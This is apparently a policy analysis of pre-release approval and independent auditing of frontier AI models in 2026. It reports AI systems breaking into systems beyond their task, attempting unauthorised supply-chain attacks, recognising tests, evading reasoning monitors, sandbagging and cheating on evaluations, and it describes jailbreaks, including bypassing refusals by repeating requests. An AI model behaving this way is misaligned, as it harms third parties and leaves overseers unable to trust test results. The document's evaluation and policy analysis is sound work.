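OpenAI published four sets of safety results in 75 days in autumn 2026. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), a report on the model's tests and safeguards, came out on 3 September. *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026) followed on 7 October, the *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) on 26 October and the *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) on 17 November. Not all of these covered OpenAI's most capable model, but even GPT-6 Astra had a successor within eleven weeks. A change plan like those the FDA accepts for devices could cover many such updates, provided the regulator can specify what it originally approved.

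It is difficult to base a release decision on tests of a frontier model because customers can modify the model, and because its abilities also depend on how long they let it work. Testers usually cap the amount of computation a model may use on a task. AISI, the UK government's AI Security Institute, found that raising the cap changes how capable a model appears and how difficult a task it can solve. A customer who uses ten times as much computation on a task as the testers did is in effect using an untested product. Drug regulators handle a similar problem by approving a dose.

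Developers also add safeguards to a hosted model, such as filters that block dangerous requests. The regulator needs test results with and without these safeguards, because someone who steals the weights can run the model without the filters. A useful approval would specify the version, tools, spending limit and safeguards that the testers used, and which changes require new tests.

### Which models to cover

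The companies that develop frontier models are fairly easy to identify for now. Carpenter and Ezell suggest that approval may work best in an industry with a few large firms, and the high cost of training could keep the number of developers small. But many more businesses build products on these models. These businesses can change the risk, and often lack the expertise or access to test for it.

Lawmakers have tried to identify the most dangerous models by how much computation was used to train them. Executive Order 14110 generally set its reporting threshold at 10²⁶ operations. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that the company had trained most of its 2026 Claude models with less than that, including some that advanced the frontier. The computation counted includes the later stages of training, according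 to *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong. One commenter there thinks Anthropic's largest models probably used more than the threshold. Even so, a law with this threshold would miss most of the year's Claude models.

Lowering the threshold would help for a while. If better methods cut the computation needed for a given ability to a third each year, a model that takes 10²⁶ operations today would take about 1.1 × 10²⁵ in two years. The regulator would have to keep lowering the threshold, and each reduction would bring more harmless models under review.

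Another possible measure is pretraining loss, which shows how well a model predicts text after the first stage of its training. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that developers adopt common limits based on loss and other measurements, and cross each one only once they can understand and monitor their models well enough. But pretraining loss doesn't reflect the second stage, reinforcement learning, in which developers teach a model to write code and solve science problems. Two models with the same loss could therefore differ a lot in what they can do.

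A regulator could combine these measures by setting a low compute threshold for a cheap screening test and requiring full review only of models that did well on dangerous tasks. This would take more work than checking one number, but it would come closer to measuring the risks the law is meant to address.

### What a regulator can see

Large training runs need large data centres, so Carpenter and Ezell suggest that the companies supplying the computing power could notice a run that a developer hadn't reported. The Anthropic disclosure weakens this idea, because the less computation a dangerous model needs, the more places there are to train one unnoticed. backslashN therefore calls the disclosure bad news for international agreements that rely on monitoring computation.

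Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* concedes that outsiders can't see what goes on inside AI companies. It proposes publishing how much AI research is done by AI, how well people oversee AI agents, and how the company divides its computing power. These numbers would be useful, but a company that publishes them voluntarily could stop.

It's also hard for the public to see the tests. METR, an outside evaluator, examined internal evidence at Anthropic for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR could share its main conclusions, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying that the information could help other developers move faster. This would matter less under pre-market approval, because a regulator could read the evidence in confidence,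 as METR did. Outsiders would still find it hard to check the regulator's conclusion.

A regulator with a legal right to see everything also needs people to read it. Carpenter and Ezell note that American government agencies employed more than 60,000 bank examiners in 2022. There are fewer AI developers than banks, but no agency has comparable experience reading AI developers' records.

### Three kinds of test

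A capability test measures what a model can do when nothing restricts it. AISI ran a demanding one on GPT-6.2 Astra from 10 to 13 November 2026, before the model's release (Constantin, 2026, *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*). The test used a simulated company network called Zero Energy, which had strong security controls and, unlike the networks in AISI's earlier tests, no planted way in. The table combines the figures from Constantin and from Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026).

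| Model | Attempts that broke into the network | Median time | Median cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | All 11 that finished | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | All 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) explains that the testers switched off the models' safeguards, so the results don't show what an ordinary user could do. No security team was watching the network, and a setup mistake gave the models more initial access than AISI intended. Even with these limits, the results are strong evidence that the models can attack a well-defended network without human help.

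The failures of GPT-5.6 Sol are much weaker evidence. AISI notes that the model might have succeeded with more time or different instructions, and calls the test results "a floor, not a ceiling". Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reported that the model solved 63% of the easy challenges in one set, up from 14% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but none in the hardest category. That zero, too, is not necessarily a limit on what the model can do. GPT-6 Astra passed AISI's test, which was a different one, every time it finished.

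Biology is harder to test because nobody can responsibly ask volunteers to make a weapon. Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025) describes a substitute in which novices attempt a harmless simulation of the main steps, some with a model's help and some without. The study of this kind closest to a clinical trial so far is Hong and colleagues' *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (February 2026), which randomly assigned 153 novices to work in a real laboratory with or without help from AI models. The help made no significant difference to whether people completed a core set of tasks.

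That's reassuring about the models of mid-2025, but a trial of this size can miss a large effect. If 10% of novices would succeed unaided, a trial with 76 people in each group would probably fail to detect a doubling to 20%. The model's help would have to raise the success rate to about 28% for the trial to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference. The models had also changed a great deal by the time the results came out. A regulator that wanted such a trial for each new model would need many more volunteers and much faster laboratory work.

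A behaviour test looks at what a model does when it has a chance to misbehave. OpenAI built one after one of its models went beyond its task in July 2026 and broke into systems belonging to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The test gives a model a difficult or impossible task and checks whether it goes beyond the target it has permission to attack. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 48% of cases without its production safeguards, and GPT-6 Astra in none.

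But in late September 2026 AISI reported that, in its own simulations, GPT-6 Astra carried out unauthorised supply-chain attacks more often than earlier OpenAI models. In a supply-chain attack, someone tampers with software that other people will install. Both findings can be right, because a model may respect limits in one situation and ignore them in another. A regulator that had seen only OpenAI's result would have had a much better impression of the model.

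A safeguard test measures how well a developer's protections stop people from misusing the model. Testers often use jailbreaks, which are requests worded to get around a model's refusals. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* reports that GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests in a set of cyber jailbreaks, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. But an attacker can try repeatedly, and if each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of working, ten attempts would give about a 59% chance of at least one success (1 − 0.915¹⁰ ≈ 0.59). In practice the developer may notice and block the account after a few tries, so a safeguard test should cover monitoring as well as refusals.

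### What a clean record proves

Suppose a model passes *n* tests without a failure, and its true failure rate is *p*. The chance of a clean record is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The highest failure rate that would still give a clean record 5% of the time is roughly

*p* = 3 ÷ *n*

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Even a long run of good results can leave room for many failures in a product that people use 100 million times:

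| Tests without a failure | Failure rate still possible | Failures in 100 million uses at that rate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 30 | 10% | 10 million |
| 300 | 1% | 1 million |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 100,000 |
| 54,000 | 1 in 18,000 | About 5,600 |

The last row is about the size of a real test. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes a simulation based on more than 54,000 of the company's own coding tasks. GPT-6 Astra received roughly half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol, but it still received some. Even a result with no flags would only have ruled out rates of serious misbehaviour above about 1 in 18,000.

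The formula works well enough for everyday mistakes but not for catastrophes. In the earlier example of a model worth $10 billion that might cause a $1 trillion disaster, the regulator could accept a total risk of about 1%. If people used the model 10 billion times, the chance of disaster per use would have to be below about one in a trillion, and the developer would need about 3 trillion tests without a failure to show that.

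The calculation also assumes that the tests are independent and resemble real use. A tester may learn little more from three thousand rewordings of one question than from a few. OpenAI sensibly retests its models on jailbreaks it found earlier, but success may only show that the company has fixed the problems it knew about.

The assumption that requests are random doesn't hold for attackers, who choose theirs deliberately. If one request in a million defeats a safeguard, 3,000 random tests have only about a 0.3% chance of including one. An attacker who finds such a request can use it every time and share it with others. AISI has published an automated technique that produces jailbreaks against the best-defended systems, and each jailbreak works on many different requests.

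Testers need to search for weaknesses as an attacker would, and report how much effort it took to find them. Laboratories similarly rate burglar-resistant safes by how many minutes they withstand experts with tools. A regulator could require a model's safeguards to withstand, for a set number of hours, a skilled team with full knowledge of the defences. The result would go out of date as attackers found better methods, but it would describe the danger better than a refusal rate.

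### Models that recognise a test

Volkswagen once sold cars with software that detected emissions tests and reduced pollution only during them. Carpenter and Ezell raised the concern that training could encourage an AI model to behave well in tests and differently afterwards, which might happen without anyone intending it.

Evaluation awareness means that a model shows signs of knowing it is being tested. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes OpenAI's system card, in which OpenAI reports more such signs in GPT-6.2 Astra than in its predecessor. In some tests, the model was also better at evading monitors that read its reasoning.

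A model that knows it is being tested won't necessarily misbehave elsewhere, but there is some direct evidence that models behave differently depending on who they think the user is. Krywko's *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* describes an experiment in which the non-profit laboratory Transluce kept the tasks the same and changed who the user appeared to be. The effects were small on average, but models tended to answer employees of AI companies more cautiously. Older models sometimes wrote in their reasoning that they had recognised the person, but newer ones no longer did, which made the change in behaviour harder to spot.

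Test environments can also reveal that they are tests. In April 2026, AISI reported that an AI agent inside one of its closed test systems had worked out the institute's name, inferred who was operating it, and reconstructed some of AISI's recent research activities.

A model could also deliberately underperform on tests, which researchers call sandbagging. When OpenAI instructed GPT-6 Astra to sandbag, the model could evade the company's monitors. OpenAI had to ask for the behaviour, and its other tests suggested that the model was better behaved overall than GPT-5.6 Sol, but the experiment shows that the monitors can't be relied on to catch a model that sandbags unprompted.

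A model's ability to recognise tests could change a release decision. In the earlier example, a test caught 80% of dangerous models, so a pass reduced the chance of danger from 2% to about 0.4%, below the 0.99% limit. If half of the dangerous models that the test would have caught recognise it and behave well, the test catches only 40% of dangerous models. A pass then leaves a 1.3% chance of danger, and the regulator should not approve the model.

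The regulator may not know which of these tests it has. In October 2026 METR reviewed Anthropic's claim that its models posed a low risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment (pursuing aims their developer didn't intend). METR's best guess was that the claim was right, mainly because the models' abilities were still limited. But it wasn't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

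Testers can reduce the problem by using tasks copied from real work, as OpenAI did with its coding simulation. They can also study a model's internal workings, though researchers don't yet know how far to trust those methods. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who audits AI companies, told Krywko that testers need to sample a model's behavior when it doesn't detect that it's being observed. Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce, objected that sampling real conversations doesn't reveal new problems before they happen. A regulator would need both tests and samples of real conversations, but could run only the tests before release.

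Evaluation awareness undermines a test less when the model has to succeed at a task, such as breaking into a network, because success is harder to fake than inability. However, AISI found cheating in all its cyber capability evaluations, so testers also have to read the records to see how a model got its result.

### Danger before release

The July incident happened while OpenAI was testing the model before release, so requiring approval for release would not have prevented it.

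Independent testers have had similar problems. During a routine cyber evaluation, AISI found that AI agents had taken sustained, unauthorised action against real people and organisations. It later published an investigation into why Anthropic's Mythos 5 had attempted a supply-chain attack during the incident. It also tightened the security of its tests. A law that required several outside groups to test each model would create more places where this could happen, so it should also set security standards for the testers.

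The developer may already be using the model for its own work by then. OpenAI now requires an alignment check before it uses a new model inside the company, and it monitors everything the model does there. These measures are voluntary, but they show that a check before internal use is practical.

Drug regulators handle the same difficulty by letting a company start with a small trial based on animal tests. An AI regulator could first approve a plan for containing the model, then allow limited testing, and only later wider internal use. *Certified Safe* also recommends estimating a model's abilities at intervals during training, to see how predictably they improve. If abilities appeared suddenly between two checks, the regulator would have reason to require tighter security from the start.

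### When release is the last chance

A developer can't recall an open-weight model if later tests reveal a danger. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* points out that people can also remove the safeguards and run copies on private computers that nobody monitors. Training a model to refuse harmful requests is often easy to undo. When the Chinese open-weight model DeepSeek V4-Pro refused some of AISI's cyber tasks, the testers got around the refusals by repeating the request a few times.

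Tests of an open-weight model should assume that its safeguards will fail. The regulator should assess what the model could do after a capable group had trained it further to cause harm. This standard is stricter than the one a hosted model would face, and it could block some useful releases. Open weights let people keep their data private, adapt a model to their own work and do safety research that requires access to its parameters.

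Withholding a closed model would only delay some of the danger, because open-weight models would later catch up. AISI found that the best open-weight models performed about as well on its cyber tests as closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025, the gap was six to ten months. If the gap stays at four to seven months, an open-weight model as good at hacking as GPT-6 Astra would appear between January and April 2027. AISI doesn't know whether it will, because the recent jumps in closed models may be harder to match. But a dangerous test result for a closed model would at least give people some warning, so they could repair the systems it could attack before an open-weight model matches it.

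### Would a weak test be worse than none?

Government approval of a poorly tested model could make people careless. Suppose a model has a 2% chance of being dangerous, and a bank that isn't sure about it watches it closely enough to prevent half of the harm it might do. The remaining risk is 1%. The model then passes the weak test from the earlier example, which lowers the chance that it is dangerous to 1.3%. If the bank stops watching because the government has approved the model, the risk rises from 1% to 1.3%.

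This could happen in practice, since Kellogg relied on favourable audits of the peanut plant. But the bank's mistake was to treat the test as stronger than it was. If it had kept watching, the risk would have fallen to about 0.65%. The regulator can make this mistake less likely by publishing what the testers looked for, how much effort they made and what they couldn't rule out. It should also avoid calling any model "safe".

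An imperfect test can be valuable when a mistake would be irreversible. In the earlier example of a possible $300 billion disaster, a six-month delay for testing was worthwhile if the test caught at least 27% of dangerous models and never flagged a safe one. Without a test, the regulator would have to rely on what the developer told it.

Tests can also change how a developer releases a model. OpenAI rated GPT-6.2 Astra's cyber abilities as "Critical", the top level in its safety framework, and AISI's results supported that rating. Thesis9 reports that OpenAI launched the model with tighter safeguards against risky cyber requests and extra vetting for anyone who wanted broader access. The company restricted access to a particular dangerous ability that the tests had identified, and nobody had to prove that the model was harmless.

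The case for release is weakest when it depends on a model failing tests. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* notes that developers justify releases partly by showing an upper limit on what their models could do. That argument worked well when models couldn't do the dangerous tasks. But GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a cybersecurity test, and a perfect score doesn't show how much harder a task the model could do. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) also reports that the abilities relevant to AI research are getting harder to measure.

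As models pass these tests, developers have to argue that a dangerous model won't misbehave and that its safeguards will hold. The evidence for those claims is weaker, because a model might recognise that its behaviour is being tested, and an attacker might get around safeguards that passed their tests. A regulator should therefore demand more evidence as capabilities rise, even if a new model gets the same behaviour and safeguard scores as the last one.

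A regulator would also need to keep getting new tests. AISI spent five months building the Zero Energy test and expected it to stay unsolved for much longer, but two models solved it the first time AISI used it. The tests of GPT-6.2 Astra took only four days, so a regulator with a good test ready could decide quickly. A regulator without a new test might have to limit how long its approvals last.

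## Who evaluates frontier models now, and how independent they are

Most people who test frontier models work for the companies that build them. Developers also hire outside firms, and a few nonprofits and government institutes run their own tests. None of these outsiders can block a release, and nearly all need the developer's permission to test a model before it comes out.

| | Developer's own staff | Contractors, such as Accenture | Nonprofits, such as METR | Government institutes, such as AISI and CAISI |
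| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Who funds the work? | The developer | The developer, sometimes with the contractor's own money | Donors, while developers supply free use of their models | Taxpayers |
| Who grants access? | The developer | The developer | The developer, unless the model is open-weight | The developer, unless the model is open-weight |
| How long do they get? | All of development | Whatever the contract allows | Three to eleven weeks for METR's deeper reviews in 2026 | Sometimes only days |
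| What may they publish? | What the company approves | What the contract allows | Their findings, with the developer's redactions | Their own reports, within any terms agreed with the developer |
| Can they stop a release? | Only by persuading managers | No | No | No |

### The developer's staff and its contractors

A developer's own testers know things that outsiders struggle to find out, because they can examine a model during training, see how colleagues use it and question the engineers who built it. But they do badly on most of the earlier checklist for judging testers, because the company chooses them, pays them, decides what they test and can keep the results to itself.

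Their work can contain errors even when nobody lies. In February 2026 Anthropic argued in a risk report that Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. Part of its evidence was a survey of how staff used the model. METR (2026) reviewed the report and found that the sample was too small, the questions were too coarse, and Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no". METR would probably have rejected the conclusion based on that evidence alone, but accepted it because of other evidence, including its own tests of the model.

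Contractors are more independent of the company, but sometimes only slightly. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) announced that a unit of the consulting firm Accenture would test models and safeguards from inside Anthropic. Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in this kind of work over five years. Anthropic concedes that there is no settled way to fund independent evaluation, and no standard for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report it.

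Accenture is large enough to survive losing one client, which helps its independence. But it makes money by helping businesses use AI, so it has a stake in models reaching the market. It would do better on the checklist if it published a result that Anthropic didn't want.

### What METR could see, and what it could publish

METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* states that METR takes no payment for its evaluations, though it accepts access and free tokens (credit for using the models). It therefore has no fees to lose, but it can lose developers' permission to evaluate their models. It did 12 of the 15 model evaluations listed there in partnership with the developer. The other three covered Chinese open-weight models, for which it needed no permission.

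Evaluators may have to accept limits on what they can publish in exchange for access. When METR evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, it needed OpenAI's approval to publish its summary, and OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions about risk that depended on private information. METR (2026) reported that OpenAI checked only for confidential material and that no conclusion changed as a result. Even so, METR warned readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

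METR got a much closer look at Anthropic that autumn. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of two and a half full-time METR staff worked there from 12 August to 29 October, held about 15 interviews and reviewed internal data. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) points out that METR still lacked unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems and unreleased models.

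Anthropic could redact anything that wasn't already public. In return, METR could disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether any findings depended on them. METR used this right to publish a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. Readers therefore know that most of the best evidence is missing, which they wouldn't learn from an ordinary confidential review.

Anthropic's public and private risk reports gave different impressions of how much AI was speeding up the company's research. In the public August report, the company said the effect was "not yet" a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in the private version, the company gave a central estimate just below two and said the true figure was plausibly higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the private report's indicators. The public wording was defensible, but it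 suggested a figure further below two than the private numbers did.

In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

In its October review of another part of the same report, METR found a similar gap. Based on examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version, METR thought the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

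In both cases the public got a more flattering picture than METR did. This doesn't prove that Anthropic withheld material to look better, but outsiders can't check the reasons it gave. Redactions don't always matter this much. METR (2025) judged the redactions in an earlier Anthropic report justified on balance. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all took part in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, and METR said they had withheld nothing important to its conclusions except where the report noted it.

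In October Anthropic widened METR's access again. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) describes six METR staff working in Anthropic's offices, with access similar to that of the company's own risk teams. Anthropic can't veto their findings, but it can require redactions in categories agreed beforehand, and it decides what falls into those categories.

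Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has promised that the company won't redact a finding just because it is unfavourable. Lilian Edwards, an emeritus professor of law, told Krywko that she expects the company to decide redactions on political and commercial grounds anyway. An outside arbitrator who could read the disputed passages would largely solve this problem.

The blogger SE Gyges argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (2026) that it is not, because METR isn't independent, has too few staff and has only authority that Anthropic can take back. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a shared research centre that hosts some AI company employees. Gyges thinks the rules for financial auditors would probably require METR to recuse itself.

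I think Gyges is right about authority and mostly right about staffing. Two and a half people for eleven weeks comes to about half a year of one person's work, which is very little for a company of Anthropic's size. The criticism of METR's independence is harder to reconcile with its record, because it has repeatedly published conclusions unfavorable to its host, including that Anthropic's methods were "far from adequate" for confidently ruling out misalignment. I worry more that Anthropic has no obligation to invite METR back.

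### Government testers, and how long a test takes

Developers voluntarily let AISI and CAISI test unreleased models, so both institutes could lose access. A June 2026 executive order set up a voluntary review window of up to 30 days before release, but Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026) notes that the order gave the government no authority to approve or block a launch.

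CAISI's $15 million budget is also small for the field. METR raised commitments of about $71 million in six months, and the Accenture partnership would average at least $200 million a year from each side. On the checklist, CAISI does well on who pays but badly on whether the funding is enough to do the work properly. It also belongs to the Commerce Department, whose political leaders could press it for a particular answer.

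Outside testers often have little time. In April 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had begun giving staff and outside groups days to test its newest models, down from months for earlier ones. OpenAI replied that automation had made its testing more efficient. That's a fair answer for some tests, such as the one AISI prepared in advance and ran on GPT-6.2 Astra over four days.

Other questions can't be answered quickly. After testing GPT-5.6 Sol, METR wrote that future models might learn to hide misbehaviour from OpenAI's monitors, and that an ordinary pre-release evaluation couldn't rule this out because checking requires deep access to internal systems. Given such access, METR staff spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's monitoring and later, with a researcher from another group, three weeks attacking OpenAI's. They found new vulnerabilities at both companies.

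A regulator could therefore review a developer's monitoring and security once or twice a year, taking as long as necessary, and separately run a quick set of prepared tests on each new model.

### Levels of assurance

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), the most detailed plan for outside audits, combines slow and fast checks in a similar way. It defines an audit as outsiders using deep and secure access to private information to verify a developer's safety and security claims and judge its practices against relevant standards. The audit would cover the whole company, including internal use of models, and its conclusions would lapse when the conditions behind them changed.

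They propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), so that readers can tell how much an audit proves:

| Level | How the auditor works | What the auditor can conclude | Status in January 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AAL-1 | Relies heavily on information from the company | Mainly what a particular system is like | The best current practice, and the proposed minimum for frontier AI |
| AAL-2 | Sees more private information and relies less on the company's statements | How well the company as a whole manages its risks | A near-term goal for the most advanced developers |
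| AAL-3 | Takes still less for granted across systems, processes and risks | More confident conclusions about the whole company | Not yet feasible |
| AAL-4 | Verifies enough to detect serious deception | That the company has not deceived the auditor in any way that matters | Not yet feasible |

METR's autumn work at Anthropic looks closer to AAL-2 than to AAL-1, because it drew on interviews and a lot of private data. But neither level lets an auditor rule out deliberate deception by the company. A government that introduced an approval gate now would therefore have to rely partly on developers telling the truth. Heavy penalties for misleading an auditor, and protection for employees who report it, would be a cheap partial substitute for the higher assurance levels.

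To keep auditors independent, Brundage and colleagues want them to disclose their financial relationships and work under standard terms, so that a developer can't shop around for a lenient auditor. People would have to wait before moving between auditors and developers. Auditors would set their own test criteria, and a separate body could take away their accreditation. The full report would go to the company's board, and sometimes to a regulator, even if the public saw only a redacted version.

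These safeguards cover most of the checklist. The main gap is payment. The paper calls for urgent work on ways to make auditors less dependent on the companies they audit, but doesn't settle on one. Several of its authors also work for groups that evaluate models, including METR and Apollo Research, so they have a stake in more auditing. The amount of auditing they recommend therefore deserves more scrutiny than the safeguards, which would constrain their own employers.

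### The White House accord

Six companies have now promised to have outside audits. On 29 September 2026 President Trump and executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and xAI (now part of SpaceX) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which uses Trump's preferred term for AI. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of control:

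1. The company monitors its models' abilities and alignment during training and deployment.
2. An internal team checks that this monitoring works and that someone fixes the problems it finds.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of them and makes sure the company acts.

Trump called the two-page accord morally binding and said AI companies should police themselves. The accord created no new legal requirements, though the signatories accepted that governments might eventually turn parts of it into law.

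The accord had no deadlines until 3 December, when the companies met the administration's AI task force. According to the White House statement quoted in the Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, each company will form its internal team and hire its auditor by 31 December. Minimum internal standards should follow by 31 January 2027, and the companies will "aim to" have their board committees meet by then.

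Faisal (2026), in *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31*, notes that a company faces no penalty for missing these dates. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, adds that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. A company could therefore keep its promise by signing a contract on December 31 and receiving a report in 2028.

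The companies hire the auditors, so presumably they also choose and pay them and can replace them. Roughly the same system produced false pollution readings in Gujarat, where auditors at least had certificates they could lose. Reporting to independent directors is an improvement, because a manager who dislikes a finding can't simply suppress it. But directors answer to shareholders, who may also want the model released.

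An auditor under the accord could still be good. Anthropic presents its work with METR as part of keeping the promise, and METR takes no money. Another company could meet the same deadline by hiring a firm that wants its consulting business. Under a stronger accord, an authority would assign the auditors and pay them from a fund that all six companies contribute to. Anthropic aims to produce a proposal by 15 December on how governments could support embedded evaluators, including their funding.

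### Expertise and independence

The best argument against strict independence is that few people understand frontier models well, and most of them work for developers, used to work for them, or know people who do. Maurice Chiodo, the Cambridge mathematician who audits AI companies, told Krywko that an audit team needs an expert for every role in the development team, because it can't audit a role it doesn't understand. He also thinks auditors need to talk to staff, since getting a million documents is as useless as getting none. Waiting periods would make the shortage of experts worse, and a tester who spent a year away from frontier models would return with outdated knowledge.

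Chiodo worries that auditors with a desk, a badge and an invitation to Friday drinks will find it hard to criticise their new friends, so he doesn't conclude that auditors should be close to the company. Edwards calls the arrangement "an absolute recipe for cultural capture".

Suppose a team close to the developer finds 80% of serious problems but, to keep on good terms, reports only 60% of those it finds, or 48% of the total. A team of outsiders with less expertise finds 50% and reports them all, so it reports slightly more problems than the first team.

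| Arrangement | Share of serious problems reported |
| --- | --- |
| Team close to the developer | 48% (0.8 × 0.6) |
| Outsiders | 50% |
| Both, working separately | 74% (1 − 0.52 × 0.5) |
| Team close to the developer, with better incentives | 72% (0.8 × 0.9) |

The third row assumes that the two teams' misses are unrelated, which is optimistic if both use the same tests. The last row assumes that changing who hires and pays the experts gets them to report 90% of what they find, and the Gujarat experiment is some evidence that this can happen. Reformers could therefore keep the same experts and change who hires and pays them.

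Amodei's own comparison with resident bank examiners supports the same conclusion. The examiners work inside banks and get to know the staff, but the government employs them and the bank can't send them away. An authority could employ AI evaluators on the same terms and move them between companies every year or two, before they grew too close to the staff. It would have to pay enough to compete with developers for evaluators, which CAISI could hardly do on its present budget.

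## Approval gates that AI already meets in the United States, China and the European Union

No American law requires a developer to get approval before it releases a frontier model. In June 2026, however, the US government stopped two companies from releasing new models to most of their customers until officials agreed. China has required approval for public chatbots since 2023. The European Union requires tests and a report, but the developer decides whether to release the model.

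### The June executive order

The US government first got access to unreleased models through voluntary agreements. OpenAI and Anthropic signed theirs in August 2024 with the body that later became CAISI, and more testing agreements followed in May 2026. None of these agreements gave the government power over release.

By then the White House was planning a policy that sounded stronger. Some officials had publicly compared it to an "FDA for AI", and a May draft offered the government up to 90 days with a model, Tech Policy Press reported. President Trump postponed a signing ceremony because he worried that the policy could weaken America's technological lead, according to PBS's *Trump signs executive order that allows voluntary federal vetting* (2026). On 2 June he signed a version with a 30-day limit.

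The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), also known as Executive Order 14409, sets up a voluntary process:

1. Officials develop a classified benchmark of models' cyber abilities. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models count as "covered frontier models".
2. A developer can ask whether a model it is building is one of them.
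3. If so, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners".
4. The developer and the government choose those partners together, partly so that critical infrastructure can get the model early and fix its weaknesses.

The 30 days come before the release to partners, so the government may see a model well over a month before the public does. The benchmark measures only cyber abilities, so the process would not cover a model that was dangerous only because it could help someone make a biological weapon.

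On paper, the order provides for testing but no power to block a release, since section 3(c) disclaims any mandatory licence, preclearance or permit for new models. Just Security, a legal publication, argues that the administration could not lawfully have created such a requirement without a statute, and the order doesn't invoke one.

### How two models disappeared for 19 days

On 9 June, Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which share an underlying model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for the general public, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went only to selected partners working on cyber defence. The administration had tried and failed to stop the release, according to an Axios report that 9to5Mac quoted.

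Three days later the Commerce Department used export controls, which normally restrict the sale of sensitive technology abroad, to bar all foreign nationals from both models. The ban applied even inside the United States, including to Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. The law firm Greenberg Traurig called this the first known time the United States had used export controls this way.

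Anthropic complained in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that the letter gave no specific details of the security concern. The company later learned that Amazon researchers had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. They had got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them.

Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that several less capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could identify the same vulnerabilities. Every model Anthropic tested could produce the exploit, even its small Claude Haiku 4.5.

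If those results are right, withdrawing Fable 5 prevented very little harm, because anyone could have done the same thing with a model that stayed on sale. But Anthropic chose the tests and wanted the model back on sale. Officials might also have reasoned that if outsiders could bypass the safeguards within days, somebody would soon find a more dangerous way to do it. Anthropic replied that nobody had found a universal jailbreak (a method that unlocks a wide range of dangerous abilities) despite thousands of hours of testing before launch. The government published no evidence, so outsiders can't settle the disagreement.

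Anthropic trained a new filter that blocked the Amazon technique more than 99% of the time, but it also blocked harmless coding requests more often. CAISI tested the old and new safeguards and, by Anthropic's account, found both extraordinarily strong. On 26 June the government let some American organisations use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that officials had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve Fable 5", according to Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*.

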